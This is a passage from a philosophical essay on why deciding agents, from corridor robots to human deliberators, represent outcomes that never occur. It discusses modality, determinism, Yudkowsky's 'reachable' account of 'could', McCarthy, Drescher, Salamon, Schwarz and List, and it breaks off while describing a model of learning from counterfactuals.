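# Why agents represent situations that do not exist, and whether the possible and the actual can be treated alike

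## The two questions, and the words needed to ask them

People and some machines choose what to do by working out what each of several actions would lead to. An agent normally takes only one of the actions it considers, so most of the situations it works out never happen. Philosophers, decision theorists, and essayists on agent design have asked what descriptions of these situations are for, and whether a merely possible situation should be treated the same way as the one that happens.

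A small example shows most of the problem. A wheeled robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a charging dock and the right door to a flight of stairs going down. The robot's program is deterministic, so the same starting state and sensor readings always produce the same behaviour. The program fills in one record for the left door (robot in dock, battery full within the hour) and one for the right door (robot at the foot of the stairs, a wheel broken). It scores both records and opens the left door because that record scores higher. However many times we reset the robot to the same state, it will write the record of the fall each time but never go near the stairs.

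Why does the robot need the second record? It describes an event that does not occur and, with this program in this corridor, was never going to. Perhaps the program cannot choose the left door without something to compare it with. Or perhaps a program with only the instruction "open the left door" would do just as well, and the second record reflects only the programmer's habits.

The other question takes the record as given. Can an agent, or a theory of agents, treat the two records alike, and can it also treat alike the two situations they describe, the docking and the fall? Both records are in the robot's memory, and they are equally real. The docking also happens in the corridor, but the fall doesn't happen anywhere, or at least not in this world.

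Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could believe that choosing is impossible without the record of the fall, but that it is a mistake to give the fall any weight once the robot is safely docked. It is also consistent to believe that a better agent would not have such records, while accepting that agents which have them process them exactly as they process records of fact.

### Actual, possible, counterfactual

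A situation is a way that some part of the world is or might be, such as a commuter taking the bus and arriving late. A representation is a state inside an agent that describes a situation and is used in the agent's reasoning, whether or not the situation occurs. The docking and the fall are situations, and the robot's records are representations.

A situation is actual if it really happens, and merely possible if it could have happened but does not. In an example from the MIT course handout *Possibility and Necessity*, you came to class today but could have stayed in bed, so coming to class is actual and staying in bed is merely possible. Talking donkeys are also merely possible, but a square circle is impossible.

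A possible world is a complete way that everything might be, and the actual world is one of them. A world in which the student stays in bed also includes that day's weather and the number of fish in the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses such worlds to define the other terms. A proposition is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, necessary if it is true in all of them, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. It is contingent that you got up when you did this morning, since you could have slept longer. The robot's record of the fall is much less than a world because it leaves almost everything unspecified, so countless possible worlds fit it.

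A counterfactual is a situation contrary to what happens, or a statement of what would have been so in it, such as "if she had left ten minutes earlier, she would have caught the bus". Philosophers apply the word to a grammatical class of "if" sentences, including some whose "if" parts are true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), for example, someone says that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and offers this as evidence that Jones did ingest it. Similarly, "if the robot opened the left door, it would reach the dock" and "if the robot opened the right door, it would fall" have the same grammar, but one has a true "if" part, and while the robot is computing, its program has not yet determined which.

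People also reason this way after the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who thought about how an event might have gone differently, and made plans based on those thoughts, later did better at similar tasks. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve. This is evidence that describing what did not happen can be useful, but the experiments do not show that any agent needs to do it.

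"Could" has several meanings, and speakers switch between them easily. In an invented exchange in *Varieties of Modality*, Caesar tells Cleopatra that he could have left the palace because the doors were unlocked. She agrees, but adds that he could not have left, because he had promised to meet her there. Both are right because they use "could" in different senses. For an agent making a decision, the important distinction is between epistemic and metaphysical possibility.

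Something is epistemically possible for an agent if what the agent knows does not rule it out. PhilPapers' *epistemic possibility* uses rain in Canberra as an example. For someone far away who has not checked, it is possible that it is raining there and possible that it is not. A phone call rules out one of those possibilities without changing the weather. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, a body of information, rather than the laws of physics, determines this kind of possibility.

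Metaphysical possibility concerns what could have been so in the broadest sense, regardless of what anyone knows. A body could have travelled faster than light, since the laws of nature might have been different. The actual laws rule this out, so the MIT handout classes it as metaphysically possible but nomologically impossible (impossible given the actual laws of nature).

Something can be epistemically possible without being metaphysically possible, and the reverse. A student sitting in class knows that she is not in bed, so her being in bed is not epistemically possible for her, but it is metaphysically possible, since she could have stayed there. Gold is the standard example of the other case. Before the relevant chemistry was known, nobody could rule out that gold had atomic number 78. Yet if having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold, as the philosopher Saul Kripke's work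 suggests, then gold with atomic number 78 is metaphysically impossible and exists in no possible world.

### Open for all the agent knows, closed by the past

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defines causal determinism as the thesis that every event, including human actions, is the inevitable result of earlier events together with the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines a world as deterministic if any world that has the same laws and is exactly like it at some time is also exactly like it at every later time.

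Suppose the robot's world is deterministic in this sense, and consider a world in which the robot opens the right door instead. That world differs from the actual one at the moment the door opens. If it has the same laws, it cannot have matched the actual world at any earlier moment, because a match then would have guaranteed a match when the door opens. So it needs either different laws or a past that differs all the way back. There are such worlds, since opening the right door is neither metaphysically impossible nor, presumably, against any law of nature. Determinism excludes only the right door's opening *given this past and these laws*.

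The robot may have no information about any of this. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, whose account Caruso adopts, points out that a person who believes in determinism still lacks the time and the knowledge of prior conditions and laws she would need to predict her own action. So she can believe that one of her options is already closed without knowing which.

The robot is a harder case, because its memory might hold a full copy of its own program and every sensor reading, which is all the information needed to work out which door it will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures epistemic possibility against an agent's evidence plus ideal reasoning, with no limit on thinking power, and that standard rules out the right door from the start. PhilPapers gives a rougher definition, on which something is possible as long as nobody knows that it does not obtain, so the right door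 remains possible until the program has finished. The rougher definition suits agents that are still choosing, because an agent that had already drawn every conclusion from its evidence would have nothing left to deliberate about.

Is being open in this sense enough for a real choice? Peter van Inwagen, who works on free will, thought it beyond dispute that nobody can deliberate about an act without believing it possible for them to perform it. But philosophers disagree about what "possible" means here. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, some took this to be a belief in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while others, including Daniel Dennett, took it to be only a belief in epistemic openness.

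Van Inwagen also described a two-door case that is a problem for the epistemic view. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Leaving by either door is consistent with what he knows, yet he cannot sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by. At most he can deliberate about which handle to try. A believer in determinism seems to be in the same position with every decision, believing that all the options but one are closed and not knowing which one is open.

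Caruso answers with two conditions taken from Pereboom:

- The deliberator must not be certain that she will do the act, nor certain that she will not, and she must not believe that doing it conflicts with anything she is treating as settled.
- She must believe of each option that, if her deliberation led her to judge it best, she would under normal conditions go on to do it for that reason.

The man in the room fails the second condition, since judging the locked door best will not get him through it. An ordinary determinist meets it, and so does the robot, or at least the conditional is true of the robot: if the record for the right door had scored higher, the robot would have opened that door. This seems a good answer to the example, but it explains what an agent "could" do by what it "would" do in circumstances that do not arise, so it is only as clear as the account of "would".

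Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, argues that someone who believes she never has real alternatives cannot deliberate in an entirely rational way. To deliberate rationally she must be able to decide on one of her options, and nobody can rationally decide to do what she believes she cannot do. She can still predict her behaviour or examine her motives. Determinists need not have this problem, because they may reasonably think that determinism leaves real alternatives in place. The two philosophers disagree about what a deliberator must believe she can do in order to decide, but on either view she has more than one option in mind.

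In *Possibility and Could-ness*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2008) takes the permissive view that choosing does not require any other choice to have been physically possible. He explains "could" using the label "reachable", which a planner gives to any state that some sequence of its actions would lead to.

### Describing what does not exist

The robot's second record is *of* a fall, but there is no fall. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who brought this problem into modern philosophy, found this odd because an ordinary relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example that if Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never did. Brentano concluded in 1911 that thinking of something requires only the thinker to exist,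 and that such thinking might be better called "quasi-relational".

The robot represents a fall, which is puzzling because it is hard to reconcile with three claims: representing is a relation to the thing represented, a relation can hold only if both things in it exist, and the fall does not exist.

Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher, kept the first claim and gave up the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006), he held that every mental state has an object, which can be a nonexistent one when no existing object is available. Ponce de León, for example, was searching for something, the fountain of youth, even though it does not exist. *Meinongianism* (Reicher 2025) sums up the position as the view that there are nonexistent objects as well as existent ones. Bertrand Russell objected in 1905 that this view admits golden mountains and,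 worse, round squares. Later philosophers, such as Terence Parsons, built versions that avoid the contradictions Russell raised, so the view is not simply incoherent. But it still adds nonexistent objects to what there is, and many philosophers doubt that these fit with the natural sciences.

It is easier to give up the first claim. Suppose that a representation specifies a condition that the world may or may not meet. The robot's record specifies that the robot is at the foot of the stairs with a broken wheel. The robot, the stairs and the wheel all exist, and only the arrangement is missing. Similarly, a forecast of rain for a day that stays dry specifies a condition that the day doesn't meet, and it doesn't have to be about some nonexistent rain. A common way to make this exact is to identify the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The record of the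 fall then has the same content whether or not the robot falls, so the program can use it before anything has happened.

This reduces the puzzle but does not quite remove it. Names such as "Pegasus" have no existing bearer from which to build a condition, although a robot in a corridor doesn't need such names. Impossible conditions are harder to handle. Thinking about gold with atomic number 78 is different from thinking about a round square, but no metaphysically possible world contains either, so both thoughts have the empty set as their content. Telling them apart requires either adding worlds that are only epistemically possible or giving up the idea that contents are sets of worlds. Another question is what the worlds in these sets are, and one answer, modal realism, is that they are as real as our own.

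### Four senses of "alike"

When someone proposes to treat the possible and the actual alike, the proposal can mean at least four things.

Two situations are alike in form if the same kind of representation describes both. The robot's record of the docking has the same fields as its record of the fall: position, battery and damage.

The possible and the actual are alike in use if an agent reasons about them in the same way. For example, the agent uses the same routine to predict what happens behind either door and the same formula to score the result.

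A possible situation and an actual one are alike in weight if they count equally when an agent chooses what to do. For example, a robot already in its dock would treat them this way if it gave the fall as much weight as the docking in deciding what to do next.

Possible and actual situations are alike in reality if they have the same kind of existence. The fall would be as real as the docking if a robot lay at the foot of the stairs in some other world as concrete as this one.

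Likeness in form is easy to achieve, but it does not guarantee the other kinds of likeness. A robot that stores remembered dockings and imagined falls in one format will make serious mistakes if it uses an imagined record to work out where it is. Before the robot chooses, the fall obviously matters, because it is the reason the robot keeps to the left. The disputed claim about weight concerns the time after the choice, when the agent knows that the fall is not actual. Likeness in reality would not settle that dispute, since a broken wheel in another world could be real and still not matter to a robot in this one.

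## The view that choosing requires representing outcomes that will not happen

A program that chooses a door by comparing results needs at least two results to compare, and only one of them will happen. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) observed that people often decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different things they can do. They argued that an intelligent program would have to decide in the same way, so it would need an exact sense of "can" in which a deterministic machine has several alternatives.

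Yudkowsky's essay offers such a sense, and takes it from one of the simplest kinds of AI program.

### "Could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky begins by asking readers to explain "could" without using "can", "possible" or any other synonym. Anyone can check whether a table has three apples on it, but it is much harder to say what arrangement of matter makes it true that it could have had four, or how it differs from a table that could not have. He suggests looking instead at a program that uses something like "could" in its work.

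A simple planner has a start state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. In forward search, the planner applies every action to the start state, then to each resulting state, and so on, labeling the results "reachable". If the goal gets the label, the planner has found a plan. Any state that can be reached from a reachable state is also reachable. For example, a driver in San Jose who knows the road to San Francisco and the road from there to Berkeley has a route to Berkeley even before starting the car.

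A planner treats its own actions as reachable without any search, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. It derives "you can break a window" from the facts that you can throw a rock and that the rock would break the window, but it takes "you can throw a rock" as given.

A planner can also rule states out. In Yudkowsky's example, the task is to cover one of three 24-square boards with 12 dominoes. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino must cover one of each colour, so a board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares can't be covered. This rules out every arrangement of dominoes on two of the boards without trying any of them.

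Yudkowsky thinks the human brain runs an instinctive planner of this kind, and that its labels feel like facts about the world. When people hear that physics is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action except one is impossible. But their planner must still label all the actions reachable, which seems to contradict determinism. The essay gives no experimental evidence for this psychological hypothesis, but its account of the planner does not depend on it.

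To choose, the program assumes, for each action in turn, that it will output that action, and works out what would follow. It then ranks the results and returns the action with the best result. All but one of these assumptions are false, because the program returns only one action. On this account, "I could do X or Y" means roughly that the search has a result for X and a result for Y.

### Eighty-one endings

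Suppose the robot is in a building where every room has three doors (left, middle and right), and it has to go through four doors in a row. If no two routes lead to the same room, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible final rooms. The planner adds 3 states for the first step, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 120 besides the start. The robot will enter four of these rooms. The other 116 states, including 80 of the 81 final ones, describe situations that never occur.

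For each state, the planner stores the room, the battery charge on arrival, the previous state and the door between them. It also stores a score for each final room. This is far less information than a possible world contains. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) similarly argues that the results an agent computes when choosing are only approximate situations, and that deciding what kind of thing they should be is part of the problem of building human-level AI.

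Suppose the best score is 7 behind the left door, 6 behind the middle door and 9 behind the right door. The route to the 9 is right, left, left, middle. The first right door is heavy and opening it uses a lot of battery, so a robot looking only one step ahead would avoid it. The robot finds the 9 only when its search reaches the fourth step. Even then, the 9 is a reason to go right only if no other final room scores higher. Without other information, finding the highest of 81 scores takes 80 comparisons, because each of the other 80 has to be ruled out.

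As the robot moves, the number of final rooms it can still reach falls from 81 to 27, 9, 3 and 1. So whether a room is reachable depends on where the agent is. A room behind the left door is reachable at the start but not after the robot goes right, though nothing in that room has changed.

The planner does not always need all 80 descriptions. If it has found the room that scores 9 and has information that nothing behind the middle door scores above 8, it can drop 27 final rooms at once, as the colouring argument dropped two boards. But it still uses information about what would happen behind a door that the robot will not open.

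A planner that only needs an acceptable room can describe even fewer rooms. Suppose any score of 9 or more will do, and the first route it tries, right, left, left, middle, leads to such a room. The planner stops after describing four rooms, and the robot then enters all four. So searching does not always produce descriptions of things that never happen. But the planner still had to describe the route before it was settled that the robot would take it, and would have tried another if the score had been too low. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that look for the best option than for agents that stop at a good enough one.

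### Why the planner cannot start from its answer

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can write a decision algorithm that skips the search and just returns its output, even if the program is deterministic and that output is settled before it starts. He adds that such an algorithm would save no computing power. Before the search, nothing stored in the robot distinguishes the right door from the other two. The program will return "right", but the robot can only find this out by running the search or some other calculation that does the same job.

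It would not help the robot to predict its own choice and then act on the prediction. A commenter in a related forum discussion compared this to a calculator that is meant to display "whatever I display for 2 + 2", since any number it displayed would fit that description. If the robot goes through whichever door it predicts it will go through, any prediction comes true, even if the door leads to the stairs. To choose well, the robot has to base its choice on what is behind the doors.

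*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a forum post whose author published it with a note that they did not currently endorse it, also gives a proof that self-prediction fails in general. Suppose a subroutine could correctly predict the choice of any decision algorithm that called it. Someone could then write an algorithm that calls the subroutine and does something other than what it predicts. The subroutine would be wrong about that algorithm, so no subroutine is right about all of them.

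The proof is valid, but it concerns all algorithms at once, and a reply under the post points out that many particular algorithms are predictable. An agent can avoid being predictable by following what the reply calls the chicken rule, acting contrary to any fact it works out about its own behaviour.

The corridor robot follows no such rule. If we reset it and gave it the log of yesterday's run, it would have its answer before searching, without contradiction. Yudkowsky writes that the algorithm cannot know which output is the factual one until it has finished running. That seems too strong for every case, but it is right for a planner working out an answer for the first time, as the robot had to do yesterday to produce the log.

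### Choice as a kind of calculation

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real* (2006), holds that choosing is a particular kind of computation. In a 2009 talk summarising his position, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he imagines a virtual world run by a deterministic program, where an agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent computes what would happen if it moved each way, and moves toward the fruit. Some people would object that the agent didn't really choose, because the outcome was already determined. Drescher answers that by the same reasoning a computer never really adds up a list of numbers, since the total was determined too.

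The most useful part of his account is the cliff example, in which the agent avoids falling because it worked out what falling would be like. The description of the fall is a real event in the agent and helps keep it on the ledge. So a description can have effects even though the situation it describes does not exist.

Drescher compares this choosing agent with one that acts at random and with a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything in particular, because it thinks nothing can change what will happen. The chooser achieves more of its goals than either, so designers would build choosers and natural selection would favour them. But these are weak rivals, and he doesn't compare the chooser with an agent that has good habits and simply moves toward fruit.

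McCarthy put the idea into logical notation. *Result(a, s)* is the situation that follows if action *a* occurs in situation *s*, and the rule of choice between two actions is:

*Choose(a1, a2, s)* = *a1* if the agent prefers *Result(a1, s)* to *Result(a2, s)*, and otherwise *a2*.

In McCarthy's example, greedy John would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other. The theory of *Result* gives both outcomes without specifying which will occur, so by itself it is non-deterministic. Adding the rule of choice and John's preference for money makes the whole theory deterministic, and it follows that John takes the $2 million. The agent, he writes, uses the non-deterministic theory "as a computational device". This meets the requirement that McCarthy and Hayes set in 1969.

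On this account, whether an agent chooses depends on its internal structure. McCarthy accepted that a program that looked up its noughts-and-crosses moves in a table could behave exactly like one that compared moves, but he did not count the table lookup as choosing. He also doubted that many animals choose in this sense, and proposed an experiment with apes. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off one side or the other of a shelf. The prize bounces through six baffles and lands with the ape or with a rival. Each baffle is set in one of two ways, so there are 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them succeeded with the other 32 without more trial and error, it would presumably be following the prize's path in its head.

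This would be good evidence that apes can predict outcomes, but weaker evidence that they compare them. With only two lever positions, an ape could trace the path for one position and choose the other whenever that path ended with the rival. On those trials, it would still be representing an outcome that it then prevented.

### Salamon's "could", "would" and "should"

In 2009 Anna Salamon, writing on the same forum as Yudkowsky, gave a general definition of agents of this type. A could/would/should algorithm has a list of alternatives, a₁ to aₙ, labelled as things it "could" do, and an expected payoff U(aᵢ) for each, labelled as what "would" result. It then takes the action with the highest payoff, the one it "should" take. Humans, some other animals, and game-playing and scheduling programs roughly fit the definition, but rivers and thermostats do not.

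An agent can meet this definition and still be useless. If we fill the robot's payoff table by rolling dice, it still has a "could" and a "would" for every door, and it picks the door with the highest number, which may well be the one to the stairs. Any advantage these agents have must therefore come from some property of their payoffs, and Salamon asks what that property is. The question is hard because a deterministic agent that will take a₁ cannot take a₂, yet it has to work out what would happen if it did. In a later post, she considered how an agent might compute "would" with Judea Pearl's causal models.

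Salamon also rejects an explanation that many people find obvious, that an agent has several real options and gets the best one by thinking hard. The agent is a physical system that goes through one sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and others "taking an action". Why should a system that makes the first kind of movement do better than a deterministic system built some other way?

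Her main evidence for this view is that agents that choose by comparing possible outcomes are common. This is suggestive, but one commenter noted that people are known to make up explanations of their own reasoning. If human decisions only seem to work by comparison, humans are a doubtful example, and programs that humans modeled on themselves may be too. Chess programs are a better example, because anyone can read the code and see the comparisons.

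Another commenter distinguished F(x), the payoff the agent actually gets by doing x, from Fs(x), the payoff its model predicts for x. The agent computes Fs for every option but learns F only for the one it takes. The computation involves no contradiction, since an agent can evaluate a model of a fall without falling. But the distinction doesn't explain what makes Fs accurate for an action the agent never takes.

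### "I could jump" and "it is impossible that I will jump"

Yudkowsky uses the example of a heart attack to warn against confusing two uses of "could". A man who says he could have a heart attack at any moment is giving it some probability. If he says he could have one whenever he liked, he is claiming he can bring it about, which is false for most people.

The two uses are easy to confuse during a decision, because an agent still considering an action normally gives it some probability too. They differ for a person who is standing at the edge of a cliff and does not want to die. Stepping forward is one of her actions, and it would take her over the edge, so the fall is reachable. But if her brain is in a state from which, by the laws of physics, no train of thought ends in a decision to jump, then it is impossible that she will jump.

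Someone who says "I could jump" is describing what would follow from a certain decision, while "It is impossible that I will jump" is about which decision she will make. Both can be true, just as a locked safe would open if someone entered 4915 even if nobody ever will. A planner needs to know what would follow from every option, including the bad ones. If it had to establish that jumping might really happen before working out what jumping leads to, it could never use the result to rule jumping out.

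### Does the label explain possibility?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that its explanation of possibility is circular, because it relies on reachable states, and a reachable state is one that it is possible to reach. The reader argued that the essay at best explains why people feel that things are possible.

The objection is partly right. As a mark in the planner's memory, the label is no more mysterious than any other stored bit. But the label can be wrong. If the robot's map shows a bridge that collapsed last night, the planner will label the far bank reachable even though driving forward would not take the robot across. Whether the label is correct therefore depends on what actions would lead to, including actions that nobody takes. Yudkowsky has explained "could" in terms of "would", which is progress, but the explanation is complete only if "would" can be explained without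 going back to "could".

The account also doesn't cover possibilities that have nothing to do with agents, such as the Earth having had two moons. It is hard to describe "could" in a world of apples and tables with no agents, and Yudkowsky takes this as a clue that possibility is in the mind, just as a 50% chance of heads is a fact about the person guessing and not about a coin that has already landed. A philosopher who believes in metaphysical possibility would say that he is talking about something else. Facts about planners don't settle this disagreement, since a planner would need its labels in either case.

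### "If I wanted" and an old theory of ability

Yudkowsky advises saying "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". This resembles a view A. J. Ayer stated in 1954, that saying I could have acted otherwise means, in part, that I would have done so if I had so chosen. Most philosophers now think this view, called the conditional analysis of ability, fails.

In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace describe the standard kind of counterexample to the analysis, which comes from Keith Lehrer. Mary has a pathological phobia of red sweets because they remind her of drops of blood, and someone offers her a bowl of them. If she tried to take one, she would succeed, since in the closest world where she tries, she has somehow lost the phobia. The analysis therefore implies that she can take one. But it seems she can't, because she can't even try. According to Roderick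 Chisholm, the analysis fails because it leaves open whether the agent is able to try.

Later versions are meant to close this gap. One, by Mandelkern and two co-authors, is limited to options that are practically available to the agent. In another, from David Lewis's posthumously published notes, an agent can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. A basic action is one you can do without having to do anything else first, such as raising your arm. Kearl and Wallace argue that both versions assume the ability to perform basic actions, when that ability was what needed explaining.

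"Primitively reachable" has the same gap. Yudkowsky's planner doesn't work out that it can throw the rock, because the programmer put throwing on its list of actions. This is a serious omission in a theory of free will. It matters less for explaining what a planner does, since a planner must start from a list of actions but doesn't need a theory of why they are on it.

We can treat Mary's case in two ways. We can take "pick up a sweet" off her list of options, but then we need a way to decide what belongs on the list. Or we can say that she is like the woman on the cliff, who could jump but will never want to. Schwarz takes this second view of phobias in *The Mystery of Agency*. He thinks that phobias are a type of fear, and that fear makes an option extremely unattractive without removing it. This view fits the planner well, although many people will still doubt that Mary could have taken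 a sweet.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) gives his own definition of "can", which avoids the simple conditional. He contrasts falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person falling will reach the ground whatever she believes or wants, but the hiker's path depends on her beliefs and desires. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation of the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. He admits that this is vague, because it is unclear whether wanting to touch a spider is a "possible variation" for someone with severe arachnophobia.

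### Being wrong about one's options

An agent can also be mistaken about what it can do. Schwarz adapts a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which Jill, a doctor, treats a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill doesn't know which is which, so she should give drug A. But suppose somebody has thrown away drug A and put the lethal drug in its packet. Jill's internal planner labels "give drug A" as reachable, though nothing she can do would count as giving it.

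Even if we describe her option only as giving whatever is in the packet, she might be unable to do it, because the packet might be empty or she might be about to have a seizure. Each time we describe the option more cautiously, we can think of another way for it to fail. Many decision theorists conclude that an agent really chooses between inner acts, such as trying or deciding. Schwarz calls these "willing" and finds it puzzling that anyone should have perfect information about which of them are available.

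His solution is a design for a robot that chooses between motor commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which normally sends a current down a particular wire. Its database records their likely effects. For example, X₂ usually raises the left arm, but if the arm is next to a wall, it presses the arm against the wall. The command X₂ doesn't describe anything, not even the current it normally sends, so the robot cannot be wrong about it in the way that Jill is wrong about drug A.

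The robot can therefore treat all its commands as always available. If it is switched off, it can't issue X₂, but then it has no decision to make either. Schwarz's design improves on Yudkowsky's example, in which throwing a rock was primitively reachable, because someone whose arm has gone numb can be wrong about whether they can throw a rock. In Schwarz's design, only the commands are primitive, and the throw is a result that may not follow. It is convenient for the robot to represent its options as if its powers were infallible, though Schwarz doesn't claim that they are.

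The same design explains how an agent can treat several options as open in a deterministic world. Schwarz's Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. The robot is designed to avoid this reasoning: its database contains the likely effects of each command but nothing about the command's causes. The commands then look like interventions from outside the causal order, even though each has ordinary causes in the robot's processor.

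Drescher accepts some reasoning from an action to the past. He defines a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. In a deterministic universe, if he raises his right hand now, the universe had this property a billion years ago. He cannot cause or change that, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about it as about raising his hand. Schwarz would not want a robot to choose a command because it prefers the past that goes with it, since the robot has no real influence on the past. They disagree about what to hold fixed when working out what would happen, but both have the agent represent actions it won't take. Drescher acknowledges that his case needs a theory of "would" that he doesn't provide.

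### Forks at the level of the agent

So far the alternatives have been in the agent's representations. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks that they are also in the world. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, defends three theses:

- We cannot explain human behaviour, in everyday life or in the social sciences, without treating people as agents.
- Explaining what someone does as the act of an agent presupposes that they had alternatives, because such explanations say why the person did one thing *rather than* another.
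- These alternatives are compatible with deterministic physics, because what is possible for an agent is a different matter from what is physically possible.

The third thesis depends on the fact that psychological descriptions leave out physical detail. Suppose two arrangements of particles, *p* and *q*, both count as "Anna is in the kitchen, deciding what to drink". Under the laws of physics, *p* can only lead to her making coffee, and *q* can only lead to her making tea. But the psychological description covers both, so at that level a single state has two possible successors. List concludes that the same system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, and that neither description is the only correct one.

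Yudkowsky also gets alternatives by leaving something out, in his case the agent's knowledge of its own decision, so on his account possibility is relative to a mind. List's alternatives don't depend on what anyone knows. On his view, even a scientist who had measured Anna's particles and found arrangement *p* would be right to say that tea was possible for her. List considers agent-level possibilities real because they are indispensable to our best theories of human behaviour.

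Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, a critique of List's earlier statements of the view, accepts that a system can be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one. His first objection is that this higher-level indeterminism does not address the traditional worry about free will. Economists and psychologists need alternatives to explain behaviour, but explaining a practice doesn't justify it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient religion without showing that its gods exist. Similarly, a good theory of how people choose may not settle whether anyone deserves blame. List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, so it should be assessed at that level. Wright answers that this doesn't show that the alternatives in these theories are the ones blame requires.

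His other objection is about Anna's particles. You live in London and think on Friday night, "I could go to Manchester tomorrow". You have the money and are well enough to travel. But you stay at home, and physics is deterministic, so the atoms in your body were always going to be in London on Saturday. He asks how you could have gone to Manchester without them.

List would say that this mixes two levels. Wright responds with a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surface around the slit. Someone watching only the lights would say either could come on at any firing. But suppose a detector measures an atom's velocity after release and shows that it will go through. Then it no longer seems right to say the green light could come on this time, even though the claim is about lights and the new information is about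 an atom.

I find this example convincing against List's version of the view, that the other course was unconditionally possible. It is a much weaker objection to "could" as reachability. On Friday night, the planner needs the claim that if you decided to go, you would get to Manchester. Whether that is true depends on the trains, your money and your health, and a complete list of where your atoms will be on Saturday would not make it false.

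## The view that an agent could do without such representations

The corridor robot could have opened the left door without describing the fall. Its builder could have studied the building beforehand, chosen the best movement for every sensor reading, and stored these movements in a table. A robot with this table reads its sensors, finds the matching line and makes the movement written there. It doesn't need to list options, predict their outcomes or score them.

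The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a broader version of this idea in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation". He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need a copy of the world inside it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that later AI has largely supported his view, because programs without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. But they argue that such programs still end up with a model that nobody built in.

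### A table from readings to movements

The table has one line for each reading the robot has to tell apart, so every additional yes-or-no observation doubles the number of lines. Ten observations (such as "is the dock light on?" and "is there smoke?") require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines, twenty require 1,048,576, and thirty require more than a billion. If the best movement also depends on the two previous readings, ten observations require 2³⁰ lines. A robot with eight possible destinations needs a movement for each destination and reading, so ten observations require 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 lines even without any memory.

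Suppose the robot meets 40 of its 1,024 combinations before it wears out, so the other 984 lines are never used. One of them might pair "smoke, dock light off" with "turn back". Does this line represent a fire that never breaks out?

The robot's smoke line pairs a pattern that stands for smoke with a suitable movement, turning back. The line gives the robot a disposition to turn back if there is smoke, much as a wine glass's thinness gives it a disposition to break if it falls on a stone floor. No part of the glass describes a floor, and an agent can likewise have any number of dispositions without reasoning about them. The robot reads the smoke line only when its sensors report smoke, and by then the situation is normally actual. The line also doesn't describe what would happen if the robot went on. So if a representation has to take part in the agent's reasoning, this robot acts without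 representing anything merely possible.

A defender of the planner can reply that somebody had to fill in the table. The builder wrote "turn back" after thinking about what fire does to robots, so the builder compared the outcomes in advance. That is often right, but selection can also produce a table. Suppose a thousand robots with random tables roam the building, and we copy only the survivors, with small changes, over many generations. We could end up with good tables although nobody had imagined a fall, because falls that actually happened to other robots shaped them.

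The table is also hard to correct. If the owner moves the dock behind the right door, many lines become wrong at once, while a planner needs only one change to its map. McCarthy's example of a noughts-and-crosses table works because the game is small and its rules never change. The example shows that an agent can sometimes act well without representing alternatives, but a table isn't practical for an agent with many goals in a building that changes.

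### Learning from what did not happen

Another argument is that an ideal reasoner learns nothing by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently, as Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) proved in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*. People often ask this question and treat the answer as a lesson for next time.

They use a model of prediction that two of them had built with David Schmeidler. In each period of time, the agent sees some characteristic *x*, such as "right-hand door, no sign", and predicts an outcome *y*, such as "stairs". A state of the world lists *x* and *y* for every period. A history *h* contains what the agent has seen so far, including the current *x*. A hypothesis is any set of states. For example, "doors without a sign open on stairs" is the set of all states in which they always do.

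Before seeing anything, the agent gives each hypothesis *A* a weight φ(*A*) of zero or more. It drops a hypothesis when the history refutes it. To compare two predictions, it adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that imply each one and favors the prediction with the larger total.

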